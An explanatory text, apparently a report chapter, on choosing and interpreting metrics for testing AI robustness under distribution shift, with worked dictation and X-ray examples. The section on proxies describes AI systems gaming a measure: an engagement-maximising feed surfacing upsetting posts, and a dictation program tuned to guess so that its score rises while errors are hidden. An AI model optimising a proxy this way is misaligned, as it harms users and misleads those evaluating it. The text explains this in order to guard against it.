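$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)(1-s)}$$

For example, a program might detect tuberculosis on chest X-rays with 90% recall and 95% specificity. The in-scope set comes from a lung clinic where 20% of patients have the disease. Out of 1,000 X-rays, the program flags 180 of the 200 diseased ones and 40 of the 800 healthy ones, so its precision is 180 out of 220, or 81.8%. The unexpected set comes from a screening programme where only 2% have the disease. Out of 1,000 X-rays, the program now flags 18 of the 20 diseased ones and 49 of the 980 healthy ones, so its precision is 18 out of 67, or 26.9%. Precision drops by 55 points although recall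 and specificity are unchanged, while accuracy rises slightly, from 94.0% to 94.9%.

Baygin and colleagues found that 11 of their 22 metrics change with the share of positives. These include accuracy, precision and the widely used F1 score (which combines precision and recall), but not recall, specificity or AUC.

The tester can therefore compare recall and specificity, or put the same share of positives in both sets. If users care about precision, the tester can use the formula to separate the two effects. Suppose the screening programme also uses a different scanner, which lowers recall to 80% and specificity to 93%. With 20% positives, precision would be 74.1%, so the scanner accounts for a loss of about eight points. The rest of the fall, from 74.1% to 18.9%, is because the disease is rarer. The tester should report both effects, because doctors still have to deal with the false alarms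 and ISO counts a changed mix of inputs as a robustness concern, but only the scanner's effect is a reason to work on how the program handles the scanner.

Recall can also change between populations for reasons unrelated to the scanner. Baygin and colleagues point out that their sorting applies only when the share of positives changes and everything else stays fixed. People in a screening programme may have earlier and fainter disease than patients in a clinic, which would lower recall.

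AUC has the opposite fault, because it can stay the same while the program's decisions get worse. If the new scanner raises every X-ray's score by the same amount, the X-rays keep the same order, so the AUC doesn't change, but many more healthy ones score above the cut-off. A tester who uses AUC should therefore also report recall and specificity at the cut-off that doctors will use. The cut-off has to be the same for both sets, since choosing a new one to suit the unexpected images would hide the problem.

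### Averages and the worst group

Suppose the dictation program gets 90% of words right on a hospital's in-scope recordings. The tester then tries ten unusual conditions, and the program scores 90% in nine of them and 30% in the tenth, where the patient wears an oxygen mask. The average is 84%, a drop of only six points, so the program passes a test that allows a ten-point drop, even though it is useless for patients in masks.

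The remedy is to report the score for each condition and apply the threshold to the worst one. The same goes for groups of people. At a 2021 workshop of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), panellists recommended breaking results down by subgroup and by combinations of subgroups, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation Workshop Summary*. Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT added that in healthcare, people far from the average often belong to minorities the health system already serves badly.

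Worst-group scores are less reliable than averages because each group has fewer people than the full test set. Baygin and colleagues calculate that if a system is correct for seven of ten participants, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from 35% to 93%. The lowest of ten such scores will often look bad by chance, even if all ten conditions are equally difficult. The tester should plan to include enough people in each group and, if one group does badly, record more people in that condition before interpreting the result.

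An average can also mislead depending on what the tester averages over. If one doctor dictates 9,000 words with 95% accuracy and another dictates 1,000 words with 55% accuracy, the program gets 91% of words right, but the average per doctor is 75%. *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022), a guide to choosing metrics for medical and biological images, lists this among the common mistakes, for instance when some patients have more images than others. Either average may suit a given purpose, but using the per-word average for the in-scope set and the per-doctor average for the unexpected set would show a drop from 91% to 75% here, even if the program performed identically on both.

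### Proxies and targets

Many purposes are hard to measure, so testers use a proxy, an easier measure that usually correlates with success at the purpose. A retailer might score its customer service chatbot on the share of conversations it closes without a human. This is reasonable for questions like "Where is my parcel?", since a closed conversation usually means the customer got an answer.

Suppose the unexpected inputs come from customers whose phone charger has caught fire. One chatbot passes nearly all of them to a human, and its score falls from 80% to 10%. Another gives everyone a stock reply, closes the conversation and keeps its 80%. Judged by the drop in score, the second chatbot is perfectly robust and the first is far less so, even though the first responded better. The proxy worked on the in-scope set because handing over was rarely the right response there.

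A better KPI would be the share of conversations with the right outcome, whether that is a solved problem or a handover. Handovers also need their own indicators. Somebody has to read the conversations to judge whether the outcome was right, so this KPI costs more. The NIST workshop distinguished between measures of performance, which are cheap, well defined and easy to repeat, and measures of effectiveness, which show how much the technology helps in its final use but are expensive and hard to repeat. A tester can combine them by computing the cheap measure on every conversation and the expensive one on a sample from each set. The sample from the unexpected set matters most, because the cheap measure may match the reviewers' judgments in conversations about parcels but not in those about fires.

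A measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, a problem known as Goodhart's law after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Turri and colleagues give Facebook as an example. The company wanted to help people connect with each other, and used the time people spent on the platform and the number of posts they interacted with as proxies. The algorithm that maximised these numbers learned to show people posts that upset or angered them. Turri and colleagues argue that AI makes the problem more serious because AI systems are so good at optimising whatever number their developers choose.

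The dictation program could go wrong in a similar way. If it leaves a gap where it can't make out a word, the gap counts as an error, so developers who want a higher score have a reason to make it guess. Suppose ten words in every hundred are unclear on the noisy recordings and two on the clear ones, and that three guesses in ten are right. Guessing then adds 3 points to the noisy score and 0.6 to the clear one, so the performance drop shrinks by 2.4 points. The program looks more robust, but in every hundred words of noisy recording the doctor now gets seven wrong words instead of visible gaps.

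Poretschkin and colleagues recommend using as many different performance metrics as possible, so that developers don't tune the system to only one of them. Developers can also guard against this by not using at least one KPI during development. For the dictation program, that could be the number of wrong words a doctor fails to notice. If the main KPI improves between versions and the held-back one gets worse, the developers have probably tuned the program to the main KPI in ways that made the program itself worse.

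Developers can still use the KPI while they build the system. Turri and colleagues want them to use well-chosen metrics throughout training. Maier-Hein and colleagues say the purpose should determine the metric, which can then guide the training, but they warn researchers against choosing a test metric only because it resembles the formula they used to train the network.

### Severity and confidence

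Accuracy counts all errors equally. Suppose a program that detects tuberculosis examines two sets of 1,000 X-rays, each including 100 from people with the disease. On the in-scope set, it misses 10 cases and raises 45 false alarms. On the unexpected set, it misses 30 cases and raises 25 false alarms. It makes 55 errors on each set, so its accuracy is 94.5% on both and the measured performance drop is zero, although it misses three times as many sick people on the unexpected set.

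When some errors are worse than others, Maier-Hein and colleagues generally recommend expected cost, a generalisation of accuracy that gives each type of error its own weight. If a missed case is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the weighted total of errors more than doubles, from $10 \times 20 + 45 = 245$ on the in-scope inputs to $30 \times 20 + 25 = 625$ on the unexpected ones.

Their guide also includes net benefit, a metric for judging whether basing decisions on a system does more good than harm. With the same weights, it is

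$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \frac{1}{20} \times \frac{\text{false positives}}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of X-rays. The program's net benefit falls from 0.088 to 0.069. Flagging every X-ray would give 0.055 and flagging none would give zero, so the program is still of some use on the unexpected images. A performance drop alone wouldn't tell the hospital that.

The weakness of both metrics is that their results depend on the number 20, and another doctor might choose 5 or 100. But accuracy also involves a choice, since it gives equal weight to a missed case and a false alarm, which few doctors would accept. Before the test, the tester should agree on the weights with people who understand the consequences. The tester should also show how the result changes with other plausible weights.

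A system's confidence can also matter as much as its accuracy. Two dictation programs might both fall from 94% to 85% accuracy when a television is on. If one marks most of its doubtful words so that the doctor can check them, and the other presents every word as certain, the second program is more dangerous.

A system is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. None of the five common indicators measures calibration. Baygin and colleagues constructed three sets of predicted probabilities that all had an AUC of 0.825 but had calibration slopes of 2.08, 1.04 and 0.52. A slope near 1 is good, a much higher one means that the probabilities are too cautious, and a much lower one means that they are too extreme. Turri and colleagues note that people often use confidence scores without verifying them. To check the dictation program's scores, one can take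 the words it marks as at least 95% certain and see what percentage are right on each set. If the figure is 97% on clear recordings and 80% with a television on, doctors can't rely on the marks in noisy recordings, where they need them most.

### Metrics Reloaded

The most systematic method for choosing metrics comes from medical imaging. Researchers in that field often used a metric because earlier papers had used it, even when it didn't fit the medical problem. The Metrics Reloaded consortium of 73 experts developed a procedure between 2020 and 2022 to replace this habit. They held five workshops and ran nine surveys as part of a Delphi process, in which experts answer repeated rounds of questions until they largely agree.

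The user begins by describing the problem in a standard form that Maier-Hein and colleagues call a problem fingerprint. It starts with the category of problem, such as classifying a whole image or finding objects in it. It then records what the user cares about, what the objects look like, how common each class is, how reliable the correct answers are, and what kind of output the system produces. Choosing the wrong category can lead to an unsuitable metric. For example, if the aim is to find every tumour but the metric only counts correctly marked tumour pixels, a system can score highly when it finds one large tumour and misses several small ones.

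The second step is to follow a flowchart from the fingerprint to a set of metrics. The tuberculosis program falls under whole-image classification. Because missing a case is worse than a false alarm, the flowchart leads to expected cost. The user can add a metric for each class, since a single figure for all classes can hide poor performance on one of them. AUC is the default for judging performance across cut-offs, and the user adds a calibration metric if the doctors will use the program's probabilities. The third step is to apply the metrics to the data, which includes deciding how to combine results from several images of one patient.

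The fingerprint depends on how the system is used, not on its design. Two identical networks might outline structures in images, one to plan radiotherapy and the other to track cells. Radiotherapy needs exact outlines, whereas cell tracking may depend more on the centres of the cells, so the two networks need different metrics.

Each of the ten parts of the framework needed approval from more than 75% of the experts, and no more than 7% disagreed with any part. This agreement is evidence that the advice matches expert opinion, but it doesn't show that systems chosen by following the advice work better in hospitals. Maier-Hein and colleagues acknowledge that there is no way to measure whether one set of metrics is better than another.

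The framework also covers only image tasks where the answer is a category, so a tester can't use it to choose a KPI for the dictation program. It doesn't specifically address comparing two test sets, but a tester could still use it for that by filling in a fingerprint for each set. If the fingerprints differ, say because the disease is much rarer in one set, the tester should look for metrics that suit both.

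The same group then catalogued mistakes in using metrics in *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2024). In *Advancing standards in biomedical image analysis validation*, Reinke, Tizabi and Maier-Hein (2025) wrote that most new medical AI methods never reach clinical practice, largely because of flawed validation. In 2022 the consortium had said only that unsuitable metrics could be one major reason. The stronger claim may be right, but the people making it lead the project that offers the remedy.

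*Evaluation metrics in medical imaging AI* (2025), an international review, also covers tasks that the Metrics Reloaded framework leaves out, including predicting quantities and survival times, and metrics for language models. According to *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026), participants in a workshop on trustworthy AI in healthcare proposed a standard framework for evaluating AI tools and named Metrics Reloaded as an important step towards it. Radiologists are meanwhile standardising the vocabulary. The trade article *AI metrics taxonomy aims to standardise medical evaluation* describes a 2026 report in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* that sets out a machine-readable taxonomy of metrics. Hospitals could use it to check whether two suppliers mean the same thing by the name of a metric. This would help them compare the suppliers' scores but not choose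 which metric to use.

### One indicator or several

With a single KPI, the organisation sets one threshold and the system either passes or fails, so nobody can cite a more favourable indicator after a failure. A single KPI is also easier to explain, and Turri and colleagues warn against overloading non-technical readers with information.

Most of the sources favour using several indicators. Maier-Hein and colleagues say that a single metric typically can't cover everything a medical problem requires, and they recommend combining metrics from different families. Panellists at the NIST workshop advised researchers to agree on a set of indicators and measure all of them. At the same workshop, Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic said that many somewhat reliable tests had proved more useful than a few very reliable ones.

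Clark was talking about finding out what a large new model is like, not deciding whether a system passes. In a pass-or-fail test, each additional KPI is another chance to fail by bad luck. If a system is good enough on ten independent KPIs, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly failing it, it has about a 40% chance of failing at least one. If the organisation responds by requiring the system to pass only most of the KPIs, nine good results can hide a serious failure, just as the average of ten conditions did.

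A reasonable compromise is to use one headline KPI and three or four others that cover its known weaknesses. For the doctor's dictation program, the headline KPI could be the share of correct words. The others could be the number of errors that change the medical meaning, the score in the worst condition, and the share of correct words among those the program marks as certain. Each KPI needs its own limit, and the program should fail the test if it fails any of them. It is much less likely to fail by chance with four limits than with ten, and larger test sets can reduce that risk further.

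The organisation also has to choose details such as cut-offs and averaging rules before it sees any results. Otherwise, it could pick favourable ones even with a fixed list of KPIs. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) recommends that researchers define every metric and its settings before the analysis begins and report any changes they make after the first results.

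## Turning two scores into a robustness figure

After scoring a system on both test sets, the tester can subtract one score from the other, divide one by the other, or compare both scores with those of similar systems. The choice of method can change which of two systems ranks as more robust.

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two dictation programs. System A gets 95% of words right on in-scope recordings and 80% on shifted inputs, which here are recordings of Austrian speakers. System B gets 80% and 74%. With $K_{\text{in}}$ and $K_{\text{un}}$ for the two scores, as before, the simplest figures are:

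| Figure | Formula | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on shifted inputs | $K_{\text{un}}$ | 80% | 74% |
| Performance drop | $K_{\text{in}} - K_{\text{un}}$ | 15 points | 6 points |
| Retention ratio | $K_{\text{un}} / K_{\text{in}}$ | 84.2% | 92.5% |
| Error ratio | $(1 - K_{\text{un}}) / (1 - K_{\text{in}})$ | 4.0 | 1.3 |

A makes fewer mistakes than B with speakers from either country, so at the same price the hospital should buy A, whatever its mix of speakers, even though B looks more robust by the drop and both ratios. To choose a system for Austrian speakers, the hospital should compare the scores on Austrian speakers. The drop and the ratios describe how much performance changes, which matters for other decisions.

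### Differences and ratios

The performance drop is useful for planning. A makes 15 more mistakes per hundred words when the speaker is Austrian, so the hospital can estimate the extra proofreading. The drop is also easy to explain, and researchers still use it widely. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) lists several versions of it among the metrics for language models. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (2026), a comparison of models that analyse tissue images, uses the change in AUC.

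The retention ratio is more useful for combining results from tasks with very different scores. In *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023) used it for three image tasks: identifying animals, classifying land use from satellite pictures and detecting breast cancer in tissue. For each task they averaged the ratio over three shifted test sets, so a result of 1 means no drop on average. They preferred the average to the worst result because they wanted the top-scoring models to do well on all three sets, but a model can still have a good average with one bad result.

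A retention ratio can also look good when a system is close to guessing. If accuracy on yes-or-no questions falls from 60% to 55%, the system retains 92% of its score but only half of its advantage over random guessing.

The error ratio shows how much a proofreader's workload grows on unexpected inputs. With A, a proofreader goes from 5 corrections per hundred words to 20, four times as many. With B, the number rises from 20 to 26. A hospital that hired proofreaders for A based on the in-scope recordings would have far too few in Austria, even though A still needs fewer corrections than B.

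The ratio of error on unexpected inputs to error on in-scope inputs becomes erratic when a system is nearly perfect in scope. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (Sharma and Tapadiva, 2026) tested 15 image models on pictures of white blood cells from a familiar source and three others. The KPI was the F1 score averaged over cell types. A model called RedDino scored 0.994 on the familiar pictures and 0.704 on one of the new sets, while ResNet-50 scored 0.980 and 0.416. If error is the shortfall from a perfect score, RedDino's grew about 49-fold and ResNet-50's about 29-fold. By this ratio, ResNet-50 would count as more robust, although it scored slightly lower on the familiar pictures and far lower on the new ones.

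One ratio can also improve while the other gets worse. Suppose the next version of A gets 99% of words right in scope and 90% with Austrian speakers. The drop shrinks from 15 points to 9 and the retention ratio rises from 84.2% to 90.9%, but the error ratio worsens from 4 to 10. The new version makes half as many mistakes with Austrians and a fifth as many with Germans, so a larger share of its mistakes are with Austrians. If testers publish both raw scores, readers can calculate whichever figure they need.

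Each figure also applies only to the strength of disturbance tested. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a test of image classifiers, ranked models by their accuracy drop at seven levels of contrast and found that the order could change from one level to another, which a single average over the levels would not have shown.

### Why a small drop needs a minimum score

A system that does equally badly on both kinds of input has no drop and perfect ratios. System C, for example, gets 50% of words right with both German and Austrian speakers, so its retention ratio is 100% and its error ratio is 1. B's drop may also be small partly because B had less performance to lose.

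The tester therefore needs to set a minimum score as well as a limit on the drop. With a minimum of 70% on the Austrian recordings and a limit of ten points, C fails and B passes. A also fails because it drops by 15 points, although it scores higher than B on both sets. Rejecting A makes sense only if the drop itself does harm. For example, doctors who are used to A being 95% right might stop proofreading and miss the extra mistakes when an Austrian colleague dictates. If every transcript is checked carefully, the hospital has little reason to prefer B.

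### Effective robustness

Comparing the drops of A and B is also unfair because they start from different in-scope scores. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) give a similar example, in which one model falls from 80% to 75% and another from 90% to 76%. They want to call the first model more robust despite its slightly lower score on the shifted set. So they estimate the score that an ordinary model with the same in-scope score would get on the shifted inputs, and subtract it from the model's actual score. They call the difference effective robustness.

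This requires a group of reference models with no special training for robustness. From a collection of 204 image classifiers, Taori and colleagues used 78 that were trained in the standard way on ImageNet. They scored each one on the ordinary ImageNet test and on a shifted test such as ImageNet-V2, the rebuilt test set from Recht and colleagues. Plotting shifted accuracy against ordinary accuracy gives one point per model, and for several shifts the points lie close to a line.

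The line is straight only if both axes have a logit scale. The logit of a score $p$ is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer:

$$\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This scale stretches out the scores near 0% and 100%. Going from 98% to 99% halves the errors and counts as a large step, while going from 50% to 51% counts as a small one. The researcher fits a line with slope $w$ and intercept $b$ to the reference models, and then converts its predictions back into ordinary scores. The predicted score on shifted inputs is

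$$\beta(K_{\text{in}}) = \text{expit}\big(w \cdot \text{logit}(K_{\text{in}}) + b\big)$$

where expit reverses the logit. Effective robustness, $\rho$, is the actual score minus the predicted one:

$$\rho = K_{\text{un}} - \beta(K_{\text{in}})$$

Suppose the trend among ordinary dictation programs has $w = 0.71$ and $b = -0.58$. It predicts 82% on Austrian speakers for a program with A's in-scope score and 60% for one with B's. A's effective robustness is 80 − 82 = −2 points, and B's is 74 − 60 = +14 points. For a program that scores 30% in scope, the logit line gives 23%, while a straight line through the same two predictions on ordinary axes would give an impossible −13%.

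Equivalently, effective robustness is the expected drop minus the actual drop. Given their in-scope scores, A was expected to lose 13 points and lost 15, while B was expected to lose 20 and lost only 6. On this trend, programs with middling in-scope scores have the largest expected drop, so a fixed limit on the drop is harder for them to meet even if they are no more fragile than the rest.

Effective robustness mostly helps researchers decide whether a training method is worth studying. If B's developers did something unusual, it may be worth trying on A. The figure is much less helpful for choosing a product. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) reports a real case that resembles A and B. It compares models trained on a set of questions about Wikipedia articles with models that only saw a few examples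 in the prompt (in-context learning). The best model of each kind did about equally well on 15 other sets of questions, but the trained one was more than 10 points better on the Wikipedia questions. In-context learning had higher effective robustness, yet a user who expected both kinds of question would have been better off with the trained model.

A minimum score is still necessary. C gets 50% of the words right in scope, and for that score the trend predicts 36% with Austrian speakers. It also gets 50% with them, so its effective robustness is +14 points, the same as B's.

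The result also depends on which models count as ordinary. Awadalla and colleagues used fully trained question-answering models as the reference group. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues, 2023) used image models trained first on ImageNet and then on datasets of different sizes. A stronger reference group raises the line and lowers every model's effective robustness, so values from studies with different reference groups aren't comparable. A hospital with only two programs can't calculate the figure, since a line through two points always fits them exactly.

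Even a large reference group is no use if its in-scope scores hardly differ. The models in Sharma and Tapadiva's comparison all scored between 0.98 and 0.997 on the familiar pictures, which leaves almost no variation from which to estimate a slope. The method also assumes a stable trend, which does not exist for every shift.

### Measuring an improvement

Developers who want to make a system more robust might train it on noisier recordings or change its design. Taori and colleagues measure the effect of such a change with relative robustness, $\tau$, which is the new score on the shifted inputs minus the old one:

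$$\tau = K_{\text{un}}^{\text{after}} - K_{\text{un}}^{\text{before}}$$

Suppose B is a version of A that its developers retrained to be more robust, rather than a rival product. Effective robustness has risen from −2 to +14 points, but relative robustness is 74 − 80 = −6 points. The retraining brought the two scores closer together mostly by lowering the higher one, and Austrian doctors now get worse transcripts.

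Taori and colleagues found this pattern in classifiers trained to withstand changes to pictures designed to fool them. They compared accuracy on selected video frames with accuracy on the worst of the neighbouring frames, which look nearly identical to the human eye. On one set of videos, the specially trained classifiers had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points, but those based on the ResNet-50 design had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points. On another set, the averages were +4.9 and −0.7. Relative robustness was negative on both sets because ordinary training still gave better results on the difficult frames.

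Taori and colleagues therefore say that a useful change should have both positive effective robustness and positive relative robustness. Singh and colleagues adopted the same rule and found that changes meant to improve robustness often did not meet it when little training data was available.

The rule is a good test of a claim about robustness, but a poor guide to whether users should install an update. The new version of A scores 99% on in-scope inputs and 90% on unexpected ones, which gives it a relative robustness of +10 points. Its effective robustness is about −4 points, because the trend predicts 94% on unexpected inputs for a program with its in-scope score. The developers can't claim to have made A unusually robust, but doctors in both countries should welcome the update.

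*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Speech Command Recognition Models* (2025) separates general improvement from robustness without using a trend. Its measure of general improvement adds the change in the in-scope score to the change in the shifted score. Its robustness measure divides the old gap between the two scores by the new gap and subtracts 1. If B is a retrained version of A, general improvement is −15 + (−6) = −21 points and robustness is 15/6 − 1 = 1.5.

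This lets developers use only their own system's scores. However, the robustness result grows without limit as the gap approaches zero, so a trivial change in the gap from 0.2 points to 0.1 gets the same result, 1, as a change from 20 points to 10. The study calls its measure of general improvement "fairness", although it has nothing to do with treating groups of people equally.

### Which test set counts as familiar

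A test set that the tester considers in-scope may be more familiar to some systems than to others. Suppose B's developers trained it mostly on Swiss recordings. Its 80% on German speakers would then be partly due to unfamiliarity, so a trend based on it would predict too low a score for Austrians. If B gets 95% on Swiss speakers, a trend based on Swiss scores might predict 76% for Austrians instead of 60%, turning B's 14-point advantage into a two-point shortfall.

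This problem affected some of the best-known results on robustness. CLIP, an image classifier from OpenAI, learned from pictures and accompanying text on the web, and it can classify ImageNet pictures without training on ImageNet's labelled examples. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that most ImageNet classifiers drop by about 12 points on ImageNet-V2, while CLIP models drop by about 6. CLIP models also had high effective robustness on several other shifts. To find the cause, Fang and colleagues trained models on the same pictures with and without text. The text made little or no difference, and they concluded that the more diverse training pictures were the main reason.

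In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023), Shi, Carlini and colleagues questioned whether the advantage existed. Earlier studies had used ImageNet as the only familiar test set, although CLIP's training data came from elsewhere. Shi and colleagues trained CLIP models on YFCC, a collection of captioned pictures, and compared them with models trained on ImageNet, using ImageNet-V2 as the shifted test set.

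When ImageNet counted as familiar, the YFCC models appeared more robust. Shi and colleagues then made a test set from YFCC pictures, labeled using their captions. When this set counted as familiar, the ImageNet models mostly appeared more robust. Each group tended to appear more robust when the test treated as familiar was less familiar to it.

Their solution is to predict the shifted score from both familiar scores. With $x$ for accuracy on the ImageNet test and $y$ for accuracy on the other test, the prediction becomes

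$$\beta(x,y) = \text{expit}\big(w_x \,\text{logit}(x) + w_y \,\text{logit}(y) + b\big)$$

This replaces the line with a plane above two axes. To fit it, Shi and colleagues used models trained on ImageNet, on YFCC, or on mixtures of the two. They repeated the comparison with LAION, another collection of pictures with text, and averaged effective robustness over four shifted sets, including sketches and artistic renditions. The average fell from 5.96 points using one familiar set to 0.00 using two for the LAION models, and from 2.59 to 0.77 for the YFCC models.

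Some of this reduction was to be expected, because adding another score to a regression can't worsen its fit to the models it was fitted on. But the reduction was often too large for that to be a likely explanation. In the LAION comparison, the predictions accounted for 22% of the variation in scores on artistic renditions before the second score was added, and 98% after.

Shi and colleagues also tested the method on downloaded models that they had left out of the fit. For the CLIP models trained on LAION, average effective robustness fell from 22.6 points to 1.3. These models still had an advantage of 7.5 points on artistic renditions, but their results on the other three sets were close to zero.

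The finding doesn't change any model's accuracy. A CLIP model that drops by 6 points on ImageNet-V2 still drops by 6 points, and someone who needs to classify such pictures can choose it for its score. Shi and colleagues dispute the claim that CLIP models do better on unfamiliar pictures than their performance on familiar ones would predict. Fang and colleagues could reply that broader training data is a good way to make more pictures familiar. Both accounts credit the data, but they differ on whether to call the result robustness.

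The method only works if the tester knows what each model was trained on, which rules out models whose developers keep their training data secret. Shi and colleagues also note that the shifted test sets may be familiar to models trained on huge collections from the web. In that case, a high score on the sketches might only mean that the model was trained on plenty of sketches.

### Changing the point of comparison

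The term "effective robustness" also has a second meaning. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (Ponnock, 2026) uses it for the retention ratio and notes the conflict with the earlier definition. A's effective robustness is 0.84 under Ponnock's definition and −2 points under the one from Taori and colleagues.

The two meanings can lead to opposite conclusions. Ponnock trained image classifiers to copy how a teacher model distributes its attention across a picture, and stopped their training at different times. Across 15 runs, the retention ratio rose with the length of training (correlation 0.978), but effective robustness, which is measured against a trend, fell. The new version of A shows how both can happen. Its score on Austrian speakers improved, but by less than the trend predicted, so its retention ratio rose from 84.2% to 90.9% while its effective robustness fell from −2 to about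 −4.

When systems have the same in-scope score, the drop, both ratios and effective robustness all rank them in the same order, because only the shifted scores differ. Ponnock made such comparisons possible by saving a copy of each model every five epochs (passes through the training data). A's developers could similarly find an earlier copy of A that got 80% in scope and test it on Austrian speakers. If that copy gets 60%, B's 74% is a real advantage at that level of accuracy. If it gets 73%, A already had most of B's apparent robustness before it became more accurate.

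*LENS*, a test method for language models from *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026), tests two models on the shifted prompts, one trained on a different group of user prompts and one trained on the shifted prompts themselves. The second model's score replaces the in-scope score as the reference point. For dictation, the developers could train a second copy of A on Austrian speech. If that copy gets 84% of words right on the Austrian recordings, A's 80% is only four points below what suitable training achieves. The other 11 points of A's drop would probably be due to something else, such as poorer recordings. The developers would need enough Austrian speech to train the second copy, so they can't use this method for conditions they have barely sampled.

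## Deciding whether the gap is acceptable

With a limit of ten points on the drop between German and Austrian speakers, A failed and B passed. But both drops were measured on a limited number of recordings, and other recordings would have given slightly different results. If B's drop would be 12 points over an unlimited number of recordings, B passed only because of which recordings were used.

### How uncertain a measured drop is

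Say the hospital tested each program on 1,000 German recordings and 200 Austrian ones, each of a single word from a different speaker. With $n_{\text{in}}$ and $n_{\text{un}}$ for the numbers of recordings, the usual approximate 95% confidence interval for the drop is

$$D \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{K_{\text{in}}(1-K_{\text{in}})}{n_{\text{in}}}+\frac{K_{\text{un}}(1-K_{\text{un}})}{n_{\text{un}}}}$$

If the hospital repeated the test many times, about 95% of the intervals it calculated this way would contain the true drop. A's interval runs from 9.3 to 20.7 points and B's from −0.6 to 12.6. B may therefore do slightly better with Austrians than with Germans, or its drop may exceed the ten-point threshold.

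Most of B's uncertainty comes from the Austrian recordings because there are so few of them. Even an unlimited number of German recordings would only lower the upper limit from 12.6 to 12.1. With about 750 Austrian recordings and the same scores, the upper limit would be 10.

The hospital should plan for more than 750, though. If B's true drop is 6 points, the measured drop will exceed 6 about half the time, and the upper limit will then be above 10. For an 80% chance of an upper limit below 10, the hospital would need either about 4,400 Austrian recordings or about 1,730 of each kind.

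### Two rules for passing

Under the rule in the ISO draft, a system is robust if the measured drop is below the threshold, so B passes. A stricter rule requires the upper limit of the interval to be below the threshold. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test, and drug researchers use it to show that a new treatment isn't worse than an old one by more than a fixed margin. B fails this test with 200 Austrian recordings.

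The rules differ in how often a bad system passes. If a program's true drop is exactly ten points, the measured drop will be below ten about half the time, no matter how many recordings the hospital uses. Under the stricter rule, the program would pass only about 2.5% of the time. But a good program can fail the stricter rule just because the test was small. That may be too harsh for voice memos, but it is reasonable for a doctor's dictation, where the supplier should have to prove that the program is good enough. An organisation can use the stricter rule and still follow the ISO draft, because if the upper limit of the drop is below the threshold, the measured drop is too.

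Asking only whether the drop differs significantly from zero is a common mistake, because a smaller test gives a wider interval, which is more likely to include zero. B's interval includes zero, so its supplier could claim "no significant drop". If the hospital had tested A on only 20 Austrian recordings and A had got 16 right, A's interval would run from about −3 to 33 points, and A's supplier could make the same claim.

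The audit catalogue from TÜV AUSTRIA also requires evidence that the system performs well enough, but it tests the score against a minimum rather than testing the drop. Schweighofer and colleagues derive the minimum from the business case, legal obligations and a risk analysis. The test assumes that the system falls short, and the system passes only if its results would be unlikely under that assumption. Suppose the minimum is 90% and the system gets 94 of 100 inputs right. A system with a true score of 90% would do at least that well 11.7% of the time. This is above the 5% that the auditors allow in this example, so the system fails. If it gets 188 of 200 right, which is also 94%, the probability is 3.2% and it passes.

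The hospital can apply the same test to the 70% minimum it set for Austrian recordings. B got 148 of 200 right, but a program with a true score of 70% would do at least that well about 12% of the time. The hospital therefore can't be confident that B meets the minimum or that its drop is small enough. A easily meets the minimum with 160 of 200, but its measured drop is too large under either rule. Schweighofer and colleagues report that one typical mistake they found in audits was using test sets too small for confident conclusions.

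### Related inputs

The interval above assumes that the recordings are independent. Suppose the 200 Austrian recordings came from only ten people, with 20 words each. Speakers with stronger accents will cause more errors, so the twentieth word from the same person adds less information than a word from someone new. If the correlation between two results from the same speaker is 0.1, the 200 words give only about as much information as 69 independent ones, and B's upper limit rises to 16.6 points. Schweighofer and colleagues warn that a test can become meaningless if it doesn't account properly for this kind of variation. The easiest remedy is to record fewer words from more people.

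Pairing, on the other hand, makes the result more precise. Suppose the hospital plays B 200 recordings, adds television noise to the same recordings and plays them again. B's score falls from 80% to 74%. Let $b$ be the number of recordings that B gets right only without the noise, and $c$ the number that it gets right only with the noise. With $n$ pairs, the drop is $(b-c)/n$ and its approximate 95% interval is

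$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

If $b$ is 14 and $c$ is 2, the interval runs from 2.2 to 9.8 points, so B passes the stricter test. With two unrelated sets of 200 recordings and the same scores, the upper limit would be 14.2. Pairing removes the variation caused by some words being harder than others, but it doesn't help with Austrian speakers because no such pairs exist for them.

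### What zero failures can prove

The approximate formulas break down when a system makes very few errors. If a program gets all 50 recordings right in both sets, the formula for separate sets gives a drop of exactly zero with no uncertainty, which can't be right. An exact method gives a better answer. If a system has no failures in $N$ independent trials, the upper limit on its true failure rate is

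$$p_{\max} = 1 - \delta^{1/N}$$

where $\delta$ is 0.05 for 95% confidence. With 50 recordings, the true failure rate could still be as high as 5.8%. As a rule of thumb, the limit is about 3 divided by the number of trials, so showing that a system fails less than once in 1,000 inputs takes about 3,000 inputs without a failure.

If there are some failures, the system needs more trials. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, calculated how many it takes to show with 90% confidence that a failure rate is at most 5%:

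| Failures observed | Trials needed | Measured failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0% |
| 1 | 77 | 1.3% |
| 10 | 306 | 3.3% |
| 100 | 2,275 | 4.4% |

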